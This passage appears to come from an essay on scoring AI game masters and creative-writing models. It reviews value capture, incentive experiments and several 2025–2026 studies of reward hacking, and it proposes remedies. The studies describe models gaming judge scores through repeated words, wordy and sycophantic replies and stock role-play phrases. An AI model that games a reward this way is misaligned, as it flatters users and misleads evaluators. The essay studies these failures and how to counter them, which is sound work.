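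Suppose the game software shows the four friends how many of each player's ideas the GM took up. After a few months, they are suggesting ideas to raise their counts and judging the GM by those counts. An evaluator who compared the counts with the players' ratings would find excellent agreement, but this would prove little, because the ratings would now depend on the counts.

Nguyen accepts some uses of numbers. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether they feel healthier and is ready to stop, still controls the proxy. He also describes "application capture", in which people state their values as before but use the number to decide particular cases. A player might sincerely say that he cares about the story, yet call last night's session bad because the GM took up only two of his ideas. An interview about his general values would not reveal this.

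Much of Nguyen's evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often weighed the schools' different missions, such as academic research or serving the local community. Afterwards, most applicants chose mainly by rank. The study is good evidence that value capture happens, but the applicants had careers at stake, so it can't show how often people would adopt a score in a game with friends.

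Nguyen argues that people and groups do better with values they have adjusted to their own circumstances. One of his examples is the improvisers' rule of "yes, and", which comedians refined through trial and error on stage. It works well there, but he points out that it would suit analytic philosophy badly. A benchmark that scored every creative partner on agreement would apply the rule well outside improv. A novelist, for example, may want a co-author who will tell her that a chapter is dull.

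### Rewarding originality or technical quality

Rewards can change how people work with an AI even within a single session. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two experiments, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 people wrote product pitches for a digital camera. Half the participants in each had an AI assistant.

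Half of each of these groups competed for a limited number of originality bonuses. In the other half, everyone who met a standard for technical quality, such as good organisation in a story, received a bonus.

Among people who used the AI, the originality bonus made pitches more varied on six of seven embedding-based measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but not significantly. Writers competing on originality still used the AI but kept less of its wording. In the median pitch, 67% of the wording was traceable to the AI with the originality bonus, compared with 87% with the quality bonus. Work written for the originality bonus also scored slightly lower on technical quality, as rated by GPT-6 Luna.

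Only the writers in the originality group had to beat one another to earn their bonus, so the experiments can't separate the effect of aiming for originality from the effect of competing. Because every writer could earn a bonus, the results also don't show how people write with an AI when nobody is scoring them.

A study's payment scheme can affect its conclusions about AI. A researcher who paid only for technical quality might blame the AI for similarity between texts that partly came from the payment. The AI had an effect too. In 19 of 28 embedding comparisons, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone.

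### What training on a judge produces

When developers use a score as a training reward, the model typically writes several versions of a text, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. After many repetitions, features that raise the score become more common, even if readers wouldn't want more of them.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to write short stories that were scored by a reward model, which had learned from people's choices between pairs of stories. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but the stories' score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

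The reward model could not detect this repetition because it scored each story separately. A reader may enjoy one story about a galactic empire without wanting every story to be about one.

Training a model on a judge's scores can also make it wordy and too eager to please. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to write the next line of everyday conversations. A model judge rewarded it for matching the meaning and information of the line a person had written.

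The judge's scores rose throughout training. Two people then compared the models' lines with the human ones without knowing which were which. The untrained model won 36.5% of the comparisons, but the judge-trained models won none. Their replies were long and over-accommodating, with unnecessary affirmations. A model trained directly on the human lines won 47.25%, so model size alone doesn't explain the poor results. The judge was also a small model, and a stronger one might have been harder to exploit.

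*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on human preferences often add long explanations of how well their text meets the request, even when it doesn't. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes wordiness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the four main forms of reward hacking.

Some developers replace general approval with a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training on rubric scores raised a measure of repeated phrases in a model's writing from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray characters appeared in some stories. A method that used pairwise comparisons and introduced the training in stages lowered the measure to 7.52.

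Training with a judge doesn't always make writing worse. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a judge guided by explicit principles improved a small model's Chinese greetings. Greetings are short and conventional, so this result may not carry over to stories. Jia and colleagues also found that training resisted such tricks better when the judge compared two texts than when it scored each text alone.

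### Role-play trained on a rubric

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in role-play and a partial solution. A judge scored each agent's reasoning and its replies. The rubric for replies covered conversational ability, consistency with the character, interaction with others and moving the story forward. As the rewards rose, the agents kept using gestures, thoughts and lines that would fit many characters.

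Ordinary training of this kind rewards or penalises a reply as a whole, so a stock phrase in a good reply gets as much credit as a line that only this character would say. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate how much the character's description influences each token. They calculate the entropy H, the model's uncertainty about the next token, with and without the description:

s = H(without description) − H(with description).

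If s is far from 0 in either direction, the description influenced that token. Such tokens get up to 20% more weight in above-average replies and up to 10% less in below-average ones, where the reduction makes a failed attempt less likely to discourage the model from playing the character.

Five doctoral students compared the resulting agents with others on 20 samples for each of three models. The new method won 70% of comparisons with the untrained models and 55% to 60% of those with other training methods. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't just learned to exploit the judge. But the students used the same four criteria as the rubric for replies, and they judged scenes they hadn't played in. The comparison therefore can't show whether players would enjoy the agents more, or whether the agents lost some quality that the rubric leaves out.

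On CoSER, a role-play benchmark with a model judge, a higher average score also hid a drop in character fidelity. For one model, a new reasoning format with ordinary rubric training raised the average from 41.3 to 45.8 but lowered character fidelity from 37.4 to 34.5. The new method raised the average to 47.7 but only brought fidelity back to 37.5. With another model, fidelity improved from 35.7 to 39.3.

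### Whether disclosure is enough

Defenders of measurement can reply that every evaluation needs a standard, even if it is only that the players had fun, and that the problem is hiding it. D20 Bench's storytelling score doesn't mislead anyone who knows that it counts completed adventures, and it can help a group that wants a prepared adventure.

Disclosure helps readers understand a score, but it doesn't stop people from pursuing it. Nguyen's example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. Its committee published a long report on what the ranking leaves out and called it a gross oversimplification. Governments still became intensely invested in raising their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Disclosure helps even less in training. Baldo and colleagues knew exactly which score they were rewarding, and their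 model still produced one galactic story after another.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes metrics as useful for measuring systems and motivating people, though with some unavoidable distortion. Counting a game master's contradictions does no harm if the developer treats the count as one piece of evidence and is willing to overrule it. The risk grows when a better count automatically leads to a higher rank, a bonus or a training reward. Evaluators should therefore disclose what will depend on a score as well as how they calculate it.

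### Imagining the agent with the highest score

Before using a score, an evaluator can describe the agent that would maximise it and ask whether the participants would want that agent back.

If the score counts accepted ideas, the highest-scoring GM is one that never refuses anything. If it penalizes contradictions, the best strategy is to add as little as possible to the story, because that leaves less to contradict. A GM built to win votes on single replies would try to make every reply impressive, which could be exhausting after an hour. Few groups would want to play with any of these GMs again. Scoring a GM by its least satisfied player's rating works better, because it can't score well if it leaves someone out. But it might also avoid every risk, which would disappoint a group that likes horror.

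This check depends on the evaluator's imagination, and hardly anyone would have predicted the galactic stories. It is more practical to generate several hundred stories or sessions and show participants the highest-scoring ones side by side. Some participants should never have seen the score, because players who have adopted it as their own aim may welcome the agent back only because it raises the score.

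### What the remedies can do

Reporting separate scores instead of a total would reveal losses like the one in character fidelity. But readers can still add the scores up, and developers usually have to combine them into one number for training.

Participants can also set the criteria. Before the bandit session, the swordsman's player could have asked for a fight, and the evaluator could have checked whether he got one. This fits Nguyen's argument for adjusting values to the people who hold them. But the other three friends loved a search that none of them could have asked for in advance, so players need a chance to revise their criteria afterward. Scores are also hard to compare between groups that set different criteria, so this remedy is better for improving one group's game than for ranking GMs.

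Changing the rater may not help for long. In a separate experiment on counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that favoured replies without the habits it had encouraged. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after), and the model they trained with it developed mostly different habits. As before, the reward rose and the score on an outside benchmark fell. Using several people with different tastes might work better, but this experiment didn't test that.

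Reading the output during training was more effective. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 of the stories, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour and could add one to a list. Another model checked every new story against the list, and the reward became

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the story.

With these penalties, the stories' final score on the outside benchmark was 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them. That benchmark is automated, so human readers might see a smaller difference. This method also can't catch a habit until it has begun to spread. People who read transcripts should compare many at once, because a repeated habit can look harmless in a single story.

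Keeping evaluation scores out of training is the most direct protection, but it is hard to do completely. A developer who trains ten versions of a GM and releases the one with the highest test score has still selected for that score and its errors. It helps to train on one measure and reserve another for infrequent testing. Baldo and colleagues could detect the decline in their stories because they had kept the outside benchmark out of the reward.
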